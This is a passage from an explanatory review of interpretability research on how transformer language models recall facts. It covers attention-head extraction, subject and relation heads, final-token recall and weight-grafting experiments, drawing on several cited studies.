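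MLPs at the final token have extraction events less often, in 31.3% of cases. An MLP event came after attention had already extracted the answer in 17.4% of cases, and occurred without any attention event in another 10.2%. These two figures appear to be shares of all queries, since they add up to nearly 31.3%. If so, only the MLPs extract the answer in about one query in ten, and neither component extracts it in roughly a fifth of queries.

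A query without an extraction event may still use the same mechanism. An extraction event requires the answer to rank first among about 50,000 words in the output of a single layer. If "Apple" ranks second in several layers, the sum of their outputs can still make it the prediction. The extraction rate therefore measures how often the logit lens shows the transfer in a single layer.

Lu and colleagues repeated the count in Llama-3.2-3B, recording only the first layer in which an event occurred. For English prompts, the attention heads in layer 15 were especially important.

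### What the head adds to the subject's vector

Geva and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a head simply passes on the top-ranked word at the subject token. At each extraction event, they looked up the attribute's rank in the subject's own vector. The average rank was 999.5, whereas the attribute ranks first in the attention output by definition. A few very low-ranked attributes could account for much of that average, and the attribute may have been close to the top in many cases.

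The jump could come from the subject's vector, from the head's value-output map or from both. Geva and colleagues tested the role of the vector by undoing its enrichment. They gave the attention heads in every later layer the vectors that the subject's tokens had at an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20), as if processing at the subject had stopped there. This reduced the extraction rate by up to half, so extraction relies partly on what the model adds to the subject's vector after the early layers. Doing the same to the tokens outside the subject had less effect, which suggests that their vectors are ready early.

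In newer models, the necessary processing of the subject seems to finish even earlier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's vectors at one layer and fed them unchanged to all higher layers. They used 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts per model. On average, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the right answer when they froze the vectors after about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen3 8B after about layer 8 of 36. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. By those layers, the subject's vectors either contain the attribute or contain enough information for the rest of the network to produce it.

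The same experiments suggest that the transfer takes more than one step. Hochman and colleagues also gave the frozen vectors only to the higher layers and filled the lower ones with vectors from a different subject. Llama then failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Some of these failures may come from misleading information about the other subject, but many facts seem to require later tokens to read the subject in lower layers too.

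Hochman and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the facts could be computed through an alternative set of layers, usually a longer and deeper one. They can't tell whether the model uses these alternatives in normal operation. If it can switch to one when an experiment disables the usual layers, knockout and patching will underestimate how much the usual layers contribute.

The head's own weights can be examined without running the model on a prompt. Geva and colleagues computed, for each head $h$,

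$$G^{h} = E\, W_{VO}^{h} E^{\top}$$

where each row of $E$ is the embedding of one token. The row of $G^h$ for "iPod" then lists how strongly the head would promote every word in the vocabulary if it read the plain embedding of "iPod". They checked whether the correct attribute was among the top ten words for any token of the subject's name. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head for which this was true. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, for instance, maps "iPod" to "Apple", which is the right answer for the iPod Classic.

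These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24–45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute in at least 10% of the queries, and their weights contained hundreds of such pairs, so some factual associations are in attention weights as well as in MLPs. $G^h$ only approximates what a head does, because in a real run the head reads the processed vector at the subject, not the plain embedding.

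Some of the pairs also reflect associations with names rather than facts about the subject. A head in layer 44 maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which counts as a mapping for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, and another maps "Sven" to "Swedish". A model with such heads can answer correctly because a name sounds Dutch or Swedish, even if it has learned nothing about the person.

### How the question selects an attribute

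A question that follows the name can change how much a head reads from the subject, but not what the head copies from there. The equation for an attention head shows how this limits the selection of an attribute. Let $s$ be the subject token and $N$ the final token. What head $h$ in layer $\ell$ moves from one to the other is

$$\alpha_{Ns}^{h}(q)\; x_s^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{h}$$

where $q$ is the question. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this same quantity, the contribution of one head from one source token, as an input for probes. To get its direct effect on the score of an attribute $a$, multiply it by the column $w_a$ of the output matrix that belongs to $a$:

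$$\alpha_{Ns}^{h}(q)\; c_h(a), \qquad c_h(a) = x_s^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{h} w_a$$

Only the attention weight depends on the question, while $c_h(a)$ stays the same. It follows that no single head can select between two attributes by changing its weight on the subject. The difference between its effects on attributes $a$ and $b$ is

$$\alpha_{Ns}^{h}(q)\,\big(c_h(a) - c_h(b)\big)$$

and since the weight is never negative, the question can make this difference larger or smaller but can't reverse it. If the head raises the sport more than the country for one question, it does so for all of them. Several heads together can reverse the order, because the question can give more weight to one head's contribution and less to another's.

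Suppose that the vector for Mark Messier has only two entries, 2 for "hockey" and 3 for "Canada", and that two heads read it. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first head copies the sport and multiplies it by 4, and the second copies the country and multiplies it by 2:

$$(2,\,3)\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = (8,\,0), \qquad (2,\,3)\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = (0,\,6)$$

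These two outputs are the same for every question. Suppose also that the first head attends to the name in "Mark Messier plays the sport of", and the second head attends to it in "Mark Messier is a citizen of". The rest of each head's attention weight goes to other tokens, which contribute nothing in this example.

| Prompt | Weight of head 1 on the name | Weight of head 2 on the name | Score of "hockey" | Score of "Canada" |
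|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Messier plays the sport of | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Mark Messier is a citizen of | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 |

If these were the only two candidates, the softmax would give "hockey" a probability of 99.7% after the first prompt and "Canada" 96.8% after the second. The model selects the requested attribute, although the subject's vector contained both before the model processed either question.

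Real models appear to divide the work between heads in a similar way. Using activation patching on Llama-3.2-3B, Lu and colleagues found that one group of heads mattered most for the language of a book and a different group for the classification of an animal. They then used English prompts to choose the five most important heads for each relation, removed them, and tested the model on prompts in other languages. Accuracy fell sharply on prompts the model had previously answered correctly, but removing the heads made almost no difference on those it had answered wrongly, which suggests that many of these errors occur because the model does not use the heads. The division is not complete, however, and some heads extract the same kind of attribute whatever the question.

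If a single head replaced the two in the example and copied both attributes, its output would be (8, 6) before attention weighting. With a weight of 0.8 on the name, "hockey" would get 6.4 and "Canada" 4.8. With a weight of 0.1, they would get 0.8 and 0.6. "Hockey" scores higher in both cases, so the model would need some other component to answer the question about citizenship.

One possibility is a head that reads the relation instead of the subject. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model without MLPs that recalls facts this way. One head reads the relation and promotes all attributes of the requested type, while another reads the subject and filters out attributes that do not belong to that subject. In the example, a head that reads "citizen" might add 3 to every country. "Canada" would then reach 7.8 and overtake "hockey" at 6.4, while "Sweden",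 which gets no support from the subject, would reach only 3.

An MLP at the final token could also extract the attribute, since by then the vector there contains information about both the subject and the relation. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers and found that, at the final token, attention contributes most in the middle layers and MLPs contribute most in late layers. It suggests that attention brings information about the subject to the final token and that the MLPs may then use this information to promote the answer.

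Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate the two kinds of information at the final token. They asked the 36-layer Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" For pairs of countries on different continents, they took the difference between their final-token vectors and removed the part that distinguishes continents. The remaining direction encodes which country the question is about, without directly encoding the continent information they had measured.

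On 96 test questions, this direction distinguished the two countries at every layer. Removing or reversing it harmed the answer more than random changes of the same size did, but only from layer 28 onwards. The final token's vector came to represent the continent gradually. It was closer to the correct continent than to the other country's continent for 69.8% of the questions at layer 21 (chance is 50%). The share rose to 96.9% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33.

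When Wei and colleagues reversed the direction at layer 32, the vector at layer 36 moved towards the other country's continent. The last layers were therefore still using information about which country was in question to shape the answer. But only 15 of the 96 answers switched. Deleting the direction switched none and had no clear effect on the continent at layer 36. The question also mentions continents before it names the country, so some of the selection could already have happened at the country's token. In a related task with two countries per question, Llama and Gemma models did not follow the same schedule as Qwen.

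## How much the extraction depends on the question

Geva and colleagues treat the final token's vector, once it holds information about the relation, as a query to the subject's vector. On this view, a head retrieves the owner of Beats Music because the question is about its owner. But a question that follows the name can change only how strongly the head attends to the name. A head that attends to the name equally strongly for every question therefore adds the same attributes to the final token each time, whether or not the question is about them.

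Chughtai and colleagues found heads of this kind in Pythia-2.8b, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model. They wrote short prompts by hand for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept those where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. They conclude that the model recalls facts additively, meaning that several components each push towards the correct answer and their combined contribution is much more reliable than any single one.

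### Tracing a score to a head and a token

Direct logit attribution measures how much one component adds directly to the score of one word at the final token. Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution by the token it came from. For head $h$ and word $a$, the contribution is

$$D_h(a) = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{subject}} \alpha_{Nj}^{h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{h} w_a}_{D_h^{\text{subj}}(a)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{relation}} \alpha_{Nj}^{h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{h} w_a}_{D_h^{\text{rel}}(a)} \;+\; \text{other tokens}$$

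where $w_a$ is again the column of the output matrix for $a$. The relation's tokens are "is in the country of" in the Colosseum prompt, so they include the final token.

One head in layer 22 shows why the split is useful. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head adds 1.03 to the score of "basketball" from the relation's tokens, slightly less than the 1.08 it adds to "games". It adds another 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject's tokens, bringing the total to 1.43, compared with 1.35 for "games".

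The method counts only direct effects on the score, so it misses anything a head writes for a later component to use. It also identifies the token a head read from, but the information may have originated at a different token, because earlier heads can move facts about the subject to the relation's tokens.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues averaged $D_h^{\text{subj}}$ and $D_h^{\text{rel}}$ for the correct answer over all prompts. A head is a subject head if its average contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times its average contribution from the relation's tokens, a relation head if the reverse holds, and mixed otherwise. The table also includes the MLPs at the final token. Its last column gives each group's share of the correct answer's score across the dataset, leaving out several components that lower the score.

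| Components | Subject contribution ÷ relation contribution | Words they promote | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Above 10 | Attributes of the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Below 1/10 | Many possible answers to the question | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Between 1/10 and 10 | Both | 27% |
| MLPs | Not applicable | Many possible answers to the question | 30% |

Later papers have adopted these classes. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes a relation head that responds to "The official language of France is" with "language" and "Language", and another head in the same layer that moves information from "France" to the final token. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses the three classes to study models that learn new facts through further training.

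### Attributes that heads copy whatever the question

Head 17 in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b attends very strongly to the names of basketball players, whatever the prompt asks about them, and promotes "basketball" but no other sport. Chughtai and colleagues found that a subject head still promotes "basketball" significantly after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the word is irrelevant, and they call this misfiring. Other subject heads promote a wider range of attributes. One in layer 17 promotes "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "England" and "London" for Stephen Hawking.

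The researchers obtained such lists by setting a head's attention weight on the last subject token to one and reading off the words the head then promotes. Because this procedure leaves out the question, it shows what a head can copy but not how much it copies in a given prompt. The amount depends on the attention weights, which the researchers compared across many questions about Michael Jordan. Several subject heads put significant weight on his name every time, though for some of them the weight varied, mostly without a recognisable pattern.

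The layer 17 head was an exception. It read the name more strongly when the requested attribute was a country or city, as the account by Geva and colleagues would predict. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data. A comparison of several heads on one subject is weak evidence for that conclusion.

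The model's final ranking also contains attributes other than the one requested. For the prompt "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", for example, "quarterback" ranks fifth. This is weaker evidence than the attention weights, since a word can rank highly just because its column in the output matrix resembles that of the correct answer.

### Candidates that depend on the question but not the subject

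Relation heads promote words that suit the question. For "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top words of the most important relation head are "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country". "England" comes fifth and "France" only eleventh. The output of these heads varies little between subjects.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the five most important relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different subject. The model did no worse on average for sports, but for countries the correct answer scored slightly lower relative to the other subject's answer.

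The MLPs at the final token behave similarly. For the Eiffel Tower, the words they promote most include "Niger", "Georgia" and the first part of "Burkina Faso", and they do not favour "France". For some relations, the MLPs also affect the answer indirectly in ways that depend on the subject, which the paper leaves unexplained.

Relation heads and MLPs together supply 54% of the correct answer's score, but they raise the scores of many wrong answers of the same type by about as much. When the answer is a country, for example, they raise countries above other words, but the choice between countries depends on the components that have information about the subject.

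In the Colosseum prompt, components that read the subject promote both "Rome" and "Italy", and those that depend on the relation promote countries in general. Both groups promote "Italy", which ranks first, followed by "Albania" and then "Rome". The question selects "Italy" by adding to the scores of countries, and no head has to stop promoting "Rome".

*InversionView* (2024), which introduces a different method for reading information from a model's internal vectors, supports this account. Of the 25 heads it examines, those that attend to the subject usually move its most important attribute. For "LGA 775 is created by", some heads promote words associated with this processor socket, such as "chip" and "Intel", while others promote companies such as "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". Some heads also seem specialised, including one that generally extracts languages and nationalities.

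To check that each group matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the scores and measured how much the loss rose. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. They removed only the direct contribution because later layers often compensate when a whole component is missing. The balance between the groups differed widely from one relation to another. For countries, the loss rose by 250% without the subject heads and by 710% without the relation heads. For sports, it rose by only 17% without the subject heads, but by 346% without the mixed heads and 483% without the MLPs.

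### Limits of the additive account

The paper reports a dataset of 106 prompts, although its counts for the ten relations add up to 93. Most of the answers are common words, such as the names of sports, countries and cities. The most relevant test is to ask different questions about the same subject, but this test was limited because the researchers struggled to find subjects about which the model knew several facts well. They also acknowledge that the ratio of ten is somewhat arbitrary and that mixed heads have no sharp boundary.

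Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b, but in Pythia-6.9b the relation heads often favoured the correct answer. One of these heads promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player, so information about the player's sport must have reached the relation's tokens before the head read them. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated mechanisms than the ones they describe.

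### Changes in which heads read the subject

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found a larger role for the question in four models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts state a year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and follow five completed examples about other subjects and relations. The researchers changed either the relation or only the year, and compared how the heads in each layer shared out their attention to the last subject token:

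$$\pi_{\ell h}(x) = \frac{\alpha_{\ell h}(x)}{\sum_{k} \alpha_{\ell k}(x)}, \qquad D^{\ell}(x,x') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h} \big|\pi_{\ell h}(x) - \pi_{\ell h}(x')\big|$$

Here $\alpha_{\ell h}(x)$ is the attention weight from the final token to the last subject token in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$. The distance $D^{\ell}$ is 0 if this attention is distributed across the heads in the same way for both prompts, and 1 if entirely different heads attend to the last subject token. At every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered the distribution more than changing the year did.

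A change in attention does not necessarily affect the answer, so Niwa and colleagues tested the 10% of heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation, compared with the year. On prompts they had not used to select the heads, they removed what these heads carried from the last subject token to the final token. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of cases. Removing comparable contributions from random heads in the same layers changed it in only 8% to 12%.

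If heads with fixed attention read most of the information from the subject, the gap should be much smaller. But the experiment removes everything the selected heads contribute, including whatever they would have copied for any question. It therefore shows that the heads that matter most are ones whose attention responds to the relation, but it doesn't show that this response selects the answer. To test that, researchers could leave the heads in place and give them the attention weights from a different question. The models also differ from Pythia-2.8b in size and training, and the prompts differ in format, so it isn't clear why the two studies disagree.

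### Where the model represents the request

Whichever mechanism selects the attribute, the final token needs information about what the prompt asks for. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested when this information starts to control the answer by patching the final token's vector from one prompt into another, in Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two Llama models. If the first prompt asks for the language of France and the second for its capital, a change from "Paris" to "French" means the patch transferred the relation. If the first prompt instead asks for the capital of Japan, a change to "Tokyo" means the patch transferred the subject or the answer.

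The relation became transferable 10 to 16 layers earlier than the subject. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, more than 40% of relation transfers succeeded from layer 6 onwards, while subject transfers did not reach this rate until layer 18. With a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still came first in every model. This supports the order Geva and colleagues found, although the test also covers tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses.

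In a control, Agarwal patched the vector from a question about the language of Japan into the question about the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, the patched model applied the new relation to its own subject in 79% to 86% of cases, for example by answering "French". It gave the other prompt's answer, such as "Japanese", in at most 11%. The final token in the middle layers therefore holds a request that works with a different subject. This result fits either mechanism, because the transferred vector could direct heads towards the language of France or raise the scores of languages in general.

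In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber examined which tokens supply information about the relation. They had the model repeat a sentence, filling in two names that had been blanked out. Just before the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They then trained linear probes on five examples of each of five relations, such as "child" and "crosses", to tell the relations apart, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

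| Input to the probe | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's output, from all tokens | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Each head's output, from the first name's last token only | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| The same, summed over heads | 59.6% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.6% |

The probes do much better when they can use what the attention heads bring from other tokens, so much of the decodable information about the request comes from outside the subject. When Popovič and Färber traced correct predictions back to single tokens, the highest-scoring tokens were often words that express the relation, such as "crosses", while others were words that merely tend to accompany it, such as "bridge".

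The 60% to 65% from the first name is harder to interpret. The model had already seen the blanked sentence, so the vector at the name could contain information about the relation, which it couldn't if the question came after the name. The heads' attention weights could also depend on the relation, or the probe could use the type of subject, since a bridge is more likely to cross something than to have a child.

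None of these figures measures whether the attribute is present. A probe can recognise "child" without identifying the child, so the 65% does not measure whether the child's name can be read from the parent's token. As Popovič and Färber stress, the attributions explain the probe's decisions, and the model itself may not use the same information.

### What happens at the relation's tokens

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing with the noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an original output at the relation's last token recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability, compared with 0.06 points or less at any other position. GPT-J showed the same contrast, but all the effects in Llama 2 were tiny. The relation's last token is also the final token of these prompts, so most of the measured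 processing of the relation happens where the model gives its answer.

They also computed an attributes rate for each relation by collecting 200 possible answers from the Wikidata database and counting how many were among the 50 highest-scoring words at the final token. In GPT-2 XL, this rate rose until layer 36 of 48, and blocking MLPs reduced it much more than blocking attention did. This agrees with the finding that MLPs promote many candidates of the right type. Liu and colleagues also argue that the model extracts the answer from these candidates. Part of their evidence is that the answer's rank improves as the rate rises (a correlation of 0.97), but any two quantities that rise through the layers would correlate in this way.

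The earlier relation tokens may still carry useful information even if restoring one output at such a token has a small effect, because the rest of the relation remains noisy. In prompts whose subject is a single token, Choe and colleagues found that the token right after the subject had a larger causal effect in all their models. They suggest that a one-token name gives the model too little room to gather its knowledge, so it continues at the next token. That token may also be the first part of the question, in which case this additional processing could depend on the question.

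Liu and colleagues also report a side effect of editing facts at the subject token. When ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to British, the model also gives British answers to questions about his wife and other matters. After such edits in GPT-2 XL, the original answer to an unrelated question about the same subject stayed more probable than the new attribute in only 41% of cases. Editing an MLP at the final token, where the relation is available, raised this to 79%, but the edit's success on rephrased questions fell from 96% to 72%.

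One would expect this if some heads copy from the name regardless of the question, because the edit puts "British" there before the model processes any question. But Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ROME inserts unusually "loud" facts, so ordinary attributes probably intrude less.

### Which steps wait for the question

Extraction is only partly on demand. In Pythia-2.8b, heads bring some of the subject's attributes to the final token whatever the prompt asks, and the question acts mainly by raising the scores of suitable answers. In the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, the question also changes which heads read the subject's name, and those heads have a large effect on the answer. How the scores of candidate answers are raised depends on the question in every model where researchers have examined it, but in Pythia-6.9b it also depends on the subject.

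Attributes that the question didn't ask for also reach the final token, and they do so only when the model processes that token, after the question. An attribute that appears there may therefore not have been looked up in response to the question.

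## Facts recalled at the final token without being written at the subject

An attribute first detected at the final token may have been present at the subject in a form that the logit lens or a probe missed. Ruling this out requires control over what the subject's vector contains. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gained this control by teaching language models new facts through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts). The original model was never trained on these facts, so the vectors it computes can't contain them. They then combined the two models in a single run, using the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others.

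### Why patching cannot locate recall

Activation patching replaces a vector in the residual stream, including everything that earlier layers added to it. Suppose a researcher copies the final token's vector after layer 20 from the fine-tuned model into the original model, which then gives the new answer. An MLP at the final token may have recalled the answer in layer 20, or a head in layer 12 may have fetched it from the subject. The copied vector would include the answer in either case, so the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

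Patching in the other direction has a similar problem. In a summary of the work, Nief considers replacing the fine-tuned model's vector at the final token with one from the original model. In an early layer, this may erase information that the attention heads need to choose what to read from earlier tokens, and in a late layer, it may erase what they have already read. Either way, the answer can disappear whether the patched layer recalls facts or only passes them on.

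A variant called directional patching replaces only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. But researchers usually find that direction by comparing whole vectors, so the direction can also include information from earlier layers.

### Running two sets of weights on one prompt

Dynamic weight grafting changes the weights that process a token and leaves the incoming vector as it is. (The method also gave the paper's 2026 revision its title, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.) For each component $c$, such as the MLP in layer 5, and each token position $t$, a mask $\gamma_c(t)$ determines which weights the model uses:

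$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta^{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned ones. Each grafted component takes the residual stream at that point as input and adds what its fine-tuned version would add.

One of the invented facts is that Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole star together in a film called *The Day*. The test prompt is "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", and the correct continuation begins with "Annette". To test whether the final token can recall the fact on its own, the run goes as follows:

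1. The original weights process "Sarah" and "Alexander". The vectors there can identify the actress, but they contain nothing about the invented film.
2. The original weights also process "starred in a movie". The model stores the keys and values of all these tokens, which later heads will read.
3. The fine-tuned weights process "with" in every layer. Attention heads there read the stored keys and values, and the MLPs process the result.
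4. The original output matrix converts the final vector into scores, and the researchers check whether the first token of the answer is among the top five.

If the answer appears, the fine-tuned weights at "with" must have supplied the link between the two actresses. The reverse experiment uses the fine-tuned weights only at "Sarah Alexander". If the answer appears in that case, the fine-tuned weights have added information to the representation of the name that the original model can use to produce the answer.

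The attention heads at "with" mix the two models in step 3. The value-output map of a head consists of two matrices, $W_{VO} = W_V W_O$. The model applies $W_V$ at the token being read and $W_O$ at the token where the head writes. The contribution of an earlier token $j$ is therefore

$$\alpha_{Nj}\; x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_V^{\text{pre}}\, W_O^{\text{ft}}$$

where the attention weight $\alpha_{Nj}$ comes from a fine-tuned query and an original key. The new fact can enter through the query, through $W_O$ or through the MLPs at the final token, but not through the vector at the name.

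### Results by position

Nief and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32), Llama 3.2 1B (16) and Gemma 1.1 2B (18). They built three datasets of 1,000 invented facts each. One paired real actors in invented films, another used invented actors and films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. For every fact, they wrote about ten training texts from templates, half in article style and half as questions and answers. The table gives the results for the dataset with real actors and invented films.

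| Tokens using fine-tuned weights | Correct answer among the top five |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero in all four models |
| First actor's name and final token | As often as in the fully fine-tuned model, or nearly so, in all four |
| Final token only | 53% in Gemma, against 100% when fully fine-tuned; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
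| All except the final token | Near zero in every model but GPT-2 XL |
| All except the first actor's name | More often than with the final token only, except in Gemma |
| All except the name and the final token | Near zero in all four models |

Gemma's 53% is the best evidence in this literature that a model can answer with a fact missing from the subject token. The vectors at the actor's name come entirely from a model that never learned the fact, so they can't contain it, even in a hidden form. Results on the other datasets were similar. With invented actors, the original model has no stored knowledge of the person, and the final token has to work from a representation of an unfamiliar name.

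The results also support enrichment. In GPT-2 XL, using the fine-tuned weights only at the name is sometimes enough for the original weights at the final token to produce the answer. In the other three models, the original weights at the final token almost always fail to produce it, even when every earlier token uses fine-tuned weights. Those tokens may lack the attribute, or they may contain it in a form that the original weights at the final token can't use.

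In the complete fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned weights also process the name, so they may write the attribute there as well as recalling it at the final token. Gemma's result shows only that recall at the final token is sufficient for many of these facts. Researchers could test whether it is the only source by probing that model's vector at the name, particularly for facts that the final token can recall alone.

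In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the tokens between the name and the final token also seem to matter. These models did far better with original weights at the name and fine-tuned weights everywhere else than with fine-tuned weights at the final token only. Nief and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens can also recall the fact and that the final token then reads it from them.

Adding the film's title to the prompt gave the model another possible source for the fact. Using fine-tuned weights at the title alone was not enough, but using them at both the title and the final token worked better than at the final token alone in all four models. Adding the title to the actor's name improved results in GPT-2 XL, made little difference in Llama and Pythia, and worsened results in Gemma.

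In "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", the final token is also part of the relation. The researchers therefore tried a second type of prompt, such as "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named", where the last word does not express the relation. The results were similar, which suggests that recall depends on the token being the last one before the answer. The first type is still the cleaner test of recall after the name, because the second states the relation before the name.

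### Differences between models and the scoring rule

Much of the evidence for enrichment comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8b. Two of these were among the four models in the grafting experiments, and they recalled less at the final token than the other two. The earlier studies may therefore have underestimated how much newer models recall there. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, and that GPT-2 XL may enrich names more because it has more layers. But the four models also differ in training data, normalisation and position encoding, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

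The top-five rule makes recall look more reliable than it is. Nief and colleagues chose it because a grafted model often splits its probability among different kinds of next word and may rank "a" or "the" above any name. They also published five random examples from Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the final token only. The correct first name ranked first in one of them, with a probability of 71%. In three others it ranked between second and fifth, with 4% or less. In one of these, the model gave "John" 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%. In the fifth example, the answer was not in the top ten.

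These lists suggest that during fine-tuning the model also learned to produce common answer names at the final token. Guessing common names is unlikely to explain the 53%, though, since the same five first names would have to cover half of a randomly drawn cast. Counting only the top-ranked word gave the same overall pattern, but scores were lower for the final token alone and for the name alone.

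A low score is also hard to interpret because the two models' vectors may have diverged during fine-tuning. A graft can then fail because its parts are incompatible, even if the weights contain the fact.

### Which weights at the final token contain the fact

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find out which components recall a fact. A model trained only on texts like "Tom Cruise stars in *Difficult Pair*, appearing alongside Josh Hartnett" usually can't answer when the prompt starts from Hartnett. They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders. They then grafted components from the second model into the first at the final token and tested it on the order the first model hadn't seen. Both models had learned to answer this kind of question, so general skill at the task should not explain a difference between them.

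In Gemma and Llama, grafting the MLPs and the output matrix $W_O$ of the attention heads was almost enough. Adding the queries, keys and values trained on the missing direction helped little. The MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, combined with $W_O$, accounted for most of the performance. With the MLPs alone, top-five accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. In each MLP, the matrix that detects patterns in the incoming vector and the one that writes the result both mattered.

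$W_O$ may turn the name's values into a pattern that identifies the actor, and the late MLPs may then map this pattern to the co-star. Alternatively, $W_O$ may contain part of the association itself. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, but in both cases $W_O$ does more than carry a finished attribute from the subject.

The model that knew one order had still learned about the pair, so its vector at "Josh Hartnett" might have contained some trace of Tom Cruise. A further experiment avoided this by combining three models:

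- the original model;
- a *task* model, fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentence about other actors and films;
- a *relation* model, fine-tuned on the facts in the test.

The researchers used the task model's attention but the relation model's $W_O$ and MLPs at the final token in the upper half of the layers. When they also used the task model's attention at the actor's name, the answer was among the top five in 63% of cases in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Using the task model's MLPs at the name gave no such benefit.

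In this experiment, no part of the model used at the name had learned the tested fact. The task model probably helps at the name because the name's keys and values have to match the queries the final token learned to use. Fine-tuning thus seems to have separately taught the models where to look when asked this kind of question and what to answer for this particular actor.

These results differ in emphasis from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that disabling attention harmed extraction more than disabling MLPs did. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to grafting not deleting computations. The experiments also measure different things, since disabling a component shows whether the model needs it to answer, while grafting shows whether its weights changed when the model learned the fact. A head that finds the actor's name could be essential to every answer and still use the same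 queries and keys for all actors. The grafting results also suggest that attention plays a large part in the recall itself, because $W_O$ belongs to the attention heads.

### Real articles and lighter training

Training on facts written from templates may encourage a model to store them in an unusual way. Nief also reports a test with more natural text. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five reworded versions of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at both the first actor's name and the final token again recovered nearly all of the performance. Using them at only one of these positions recovered some of it, but less than with the invented facts. Using them everywhere except these two positions did no better than the original model.

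This makes it less likely that final-token recall depends on templates, but the test is small. The original model's training data may also have included text about some of the films, written before their release.

Fine-tuning in the main experiments damaged some of the models' other abilities, so Nief and colleagues repeated the experiments with a learning rate ten times lower and added ordinary web text and film reviews to the training data. The pattern was the same, but recall through the name alone or the final token alone was weaker. Heavy fine-tuning on one type of fact may therefore exaggerate how well a model can recall facts at the final token alone.

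All the tested facts are about who appeared in a film with whom, and the largest of the four models has 2.8 billion parameters. Applying the method to facts from pretraining would require a matching model that had not learned them. It is therefore unknown how many ordinary facts a large model recalls only at the final token.

### Two-step questions

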